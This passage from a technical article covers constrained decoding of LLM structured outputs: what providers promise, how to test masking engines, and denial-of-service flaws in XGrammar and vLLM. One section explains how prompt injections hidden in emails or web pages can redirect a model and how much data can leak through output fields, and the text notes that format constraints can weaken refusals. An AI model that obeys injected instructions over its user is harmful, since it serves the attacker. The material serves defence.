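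Ferguson and colleagues suggest that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's ability to attend to the document. This is unlikely to be the direct cause, because separate software tracks the grammar and the network does no extra work for it. A mask can still change the answer by forbidding the tokens the model prefers. The experiment doesn't show how often that happened, but it shows why developers should submit their real schemas to a provider before relying on the provider's structured mode.

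### What the providers promise at the end of 2026

The documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic is specific enough to compare.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive schemas | Supported | Not supported |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| Optional fields | Not supported, but a required field can allow null | Up to 24 per request |
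| Published size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 16 fields with alternative types, 20 strict tools, 180 seconds of compilation |
| Unsupported feature | Error | Error |
| Refusal | Appears in a separate field | May break the schema, with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Token limit reached | Output may be incomplete | Output may be incomplete, with the stop reason "max_tokens" |

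The exception for the token limit is expected with local masking. A budget mask would remove it whenever the limit leaves room for a valid output. The exception for refusals is deliberate, since both companies let a safety refusal take precedence over the format. Anthropic still returns status code 200, which normally means success, for a refused request, so a program must also read the stop reason.

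Anthropic documents one exception that produces no warning. The model may return a value from a fixed list with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains "Conversation topic 3". A program that compares values exactly would reject it or, worse, handle it as the default case. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization in comparisons and to avoid values that differ only in capitals.

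Anthropic's software libraries also differ in how they treat unsupported rules. The Python library transforms the developer's schema into one the service supports, then validates the response. If the developer limits an age to 120, the mask doesn't enforce the limit, and a higher number causes an error only when the library checks the response. The Java library rejects unsupported rules before sending the request.

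Two of Anthropic's rules affect the advice to put reasoning before the answer. The service writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may also trigger a refusal, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The model can still reason freely before the JSON begins, because the grammar doesn't apply to its separate thinking section.

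In OpenAI's guide, the sample code for the older JSON mode checks for two more ways a response can end early: a content filter and a stop string set by the caller. The guide also warns that, unless the prompt asks for JSON, a model in this mode may write spaces until it reaches the token limit, a case where every step is valid but the output is never finished.

Google makes equally strong claims. Its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* promises responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema", and its current guide, *Structured outputs*, promises "predictable, type-safe results". The limits are less clear. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer complains that the documentation warns of rejections for very large or deeply nested schemas without giving a threshold. Xu and Bouyarmane put the practical limit for listed values at about 120. In late 2025,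 Google's documentation also stated that the model ignores unsupported schema properties, so the service could accept a schema without enforcing every rule in it.

### Replacing the model with random choices

The theorem covers every sequence of allowed tokens, so engineers can test the engine without a language model. At each step, a small program picks a token that the mask allows, and an independent parser checks the result. This is much faster than running a model, and it is a harder test because a model usually writes plausible text and rarely produces the unusual cases where engines fail.

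A test that picks every allowed token with equal probability explores a schema poorly. If 100,000 tokens fit inside a text value and only 500 of them contain the closing quotation mark, the test would write 200 tokens on average before leaving the first text field. Choosing the next state at random, and then a token that leads to it, reaches the later fields much sooner. Using several ways of choosing tokens is useful because they expose different faults.

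| How the test picks a token | Faults it is likely to expose |
|---|---|
| Equal chance for every allowed token | Partial characters and rare tokens |
| Equal chance for every next state | Errors in later or optional fields |
| The longest allowed token | Tokens that cross several boundaries |
| The token that leaves the most text to write | Missing or wrong length limits |
| Any special token the mask allows | Padding or control tokens inside the text |

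For a finite automaton, the engineers can check every combination of state and token, as a code designer checks every edge of a disk encoder. Asadulaev's five-field schema has about 26 million combinations. For each one, a simple reference program computes whether the token leads to a live state, and the engineers compare the result with the engine's mask. If all the results match, the masks are correct for every sequence of tokens under that automaton, although the automaton may still misrepresent the schema.

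Nested formats have too many possible stacks to check them all, but the engineers can test every stack up to a chosen height and a random sample of taller ones. They can also compare two engines. For a list of values, for example, Xu and Bouyarmane's engine and a standard automaton must allow the same ordinary tokens, so any difference means at least one has a fault. This comparison doesn't cover special tokens, which need a separate test.

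To test a budget mask, engineers should start from every live state with exactly the number of tokens needed to finish, so that any mistake in the count causes an immediate failure. For the bracket format, the smallest workable limit is two tokens. At that limit, only three token sequences should be possible: `[` `7]`, `[7` `]` and `[7` `7]`. At a limit of one, the engine should return an error before generation starts. At a limit of four, it should permit exactly 27 complete sequences and no unfinished ones.

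Testing with random choices among the allowed tokens can show that a compiled rule is too loose, but not that it is too strict, because the test can't pick tokens that the mask has removed. To find valid outputs that the mask wrongly blocks, engineers should run known valid examples through it, including examples with rare optional fields, deep nesting and unusual characters. They should also run examples that each break one rule and check that the engine blocks all of them.

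The parser that checks the results should not share code with the engine, or both may misread the schema in the same way. The developer may also need to turn on the parser's check of the "format" keyword, which describes types such as dates and email addresses, because many validators ignore it by default. Geng and colleagues turned this check on in their tests.

The same parser should stay in production. With a mask, even one invalid output that the engine marked as complete proves that some part of the system is wrong and should trigger an investigation, whereas an occasional invalid output is normal with validate-and-retry. The program should then pass on the parsed values, not the original text, because the next program may interpret the text differently. For example, if an object contains the same field name twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last.

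The engineers should repeat all these tests after any change to the model's tokenizer, the engine, the sampler or the schema. Customers of a commercial service can't choose its tokens, so they have to test it by sending difficult prompts and schemas and setting low token limits. These tests can find faults, but a run without failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, so customers also depend on the provider's own checks.

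### What a prompt injection can still control

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. It can make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. If the mask works correctly, the injection still can't make the model write anything outside the format. The attacker therefore can't crash the next program with malformed JSON, add an unexpected field or call a function that isn't on the list. A strict validator would also block such output.

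How much information an attacker can pass on depends on the output fields. Suppose a model reads customer emails and fills in one of five categories, a yes-or-no field for urgency and a six-digit order number. There are 5 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 10 million possible outputs, so an attacker can pass on at most 23.3 bits per email. A free-text field of 200 characters, with 95 possible characters at each position, can hold about 1,300 bits, which is enough for a new instruction to the next model.

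Several research groups have used this idea to protect agents, which are models that can take actions through other software. In 2025 Dennis Jacob, David Wagner and colleagues proposed separating an agent's privileges by data type. One model reads the untrusted material but can't take actions. It can pass only restricted types of data, such as numbers or choices from a fixed list, to a second model, which takes the actions and never sees the attacker's text. In several case studies, this design prevented prompt injections while keeping the agents useful.

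The restriction works best when the task needs only a few simple facts from the untrusted material, but an assistant that forwards or summarizes messages has to pass on text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also described in 2025, allows this but controls where the text can go. One model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model, without access to tools, extracts values from untrusted material in a specified format. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before every action. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

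In both designs, the main protection comes from separating the untrusted text from the part that can act. The mask helps the first model return a usable value, but it wouldn't protect the second model if that model also read the original email.

An attack can do serious damage even when the output carries only a few bits. If the choices are "reply", "refund" and "delete account", an attacker needs to influence only one choice. The safest approach is to require separate authorization for harmful actions, however few values the field allows. An attacker can also spread information over many messages if the system combines their results.

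Text fields need the most care because a valid JSON string can contain any text. A file name may point to a private folder, and a comment may contain code that runs when someone opens it in a browser. A field of type "email" may contain an attacker's real address. The receiving program must treat each string as untrusted data, for example by passing it to a database separately from the command. If a field should identify one of the user's files, allowing only names from a list of those files is safer than allowing any file name, although the model may still choose the wrong one.

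Even with the masks that Maninger and colleagues built, a web request can match a calendar service's specification and still delete the wrong appointment. The researchers ran the generated requests in a controlled environment that recorded them without sending them, and compared each with the intended request. A deployed agent can similarly hold a risky request until a person or a separate program approves it.

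An attacker could also send an irrelevant document to a program that must always return an invoice, leading the model to invent the data. The schema should therefore include a way to report that no answer exists.

Format constraints can also be misused to weaken a model's refusals, so services need safety checks that don't depend on the format.

### Attacks on the constraint engine

An engine that accepts schemas from its users can be attacked through them, because compiling a schema can take far more time and memory than its length suggests. One slow request can delay everyone else on the server. Developers published several vulnerabilities of this kind in 2025, in XGrammar and vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models.

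| Software | What a crafted request could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with Outlines | Fill the disk, because the server kept a compiled copy of every new schema | Version 0.8.0 turned off this storage by default |
| XGrammar | Fill the memory, because its store of compiled schemas had no size limit | Version 0.1.18 added a limit |
| vLLM | Crash the server with an invalid schema or regular expression | Version 0.9.0 handled the error |
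| XGrammar | Crash the program with endless recursion in a grammar | Version 0.1.21 corrected the recursion |
| XGrammar 0.1.23 | Occupy the processor for a long time with a very large grammar | Version 0.1.24 corrected the slow step |

These five faults made the service unavailable, which the format guarantee doesn't cover. None of them made the model's output invalid. An engine could have all five and still pass every test of its masks.

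Even ordinary schemas can be slow to compile. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Outlines took up to 19.5 seconds to compile one schema, while XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema. A time limit on compilation helps only if it is short enough for the expected traffic. With a limit of 180 seconds, ten deliberately slow schemas a minute would keep 30 compilation processes constantly busy.

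If the developer writes all the schemas, the best protection is to compile them before the service starts. Users can then influence the prompt but not the compiler. This protection disappears if the program builds a schema from user data, for example by turning the names of a customer's files into a list of permitted values. In that case, the program should limit the number and length of the values before building the schema.

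A service that accepts arbitrary schemas should compile them in a separate process with strict limits on time and memory, so that a crash doesn't stop the model server. It also needs to limit each customer's share of the stored schemas.

Stored schemas can also expose private information. Anthropic keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, separately from prompts and responses and without the same privacy protections. It warns customers not to put protected health information in field names, listed values or patterns for this reason. So a list of patients' names should stay in the prompt, even though a mask built from it would prevent misspellings.
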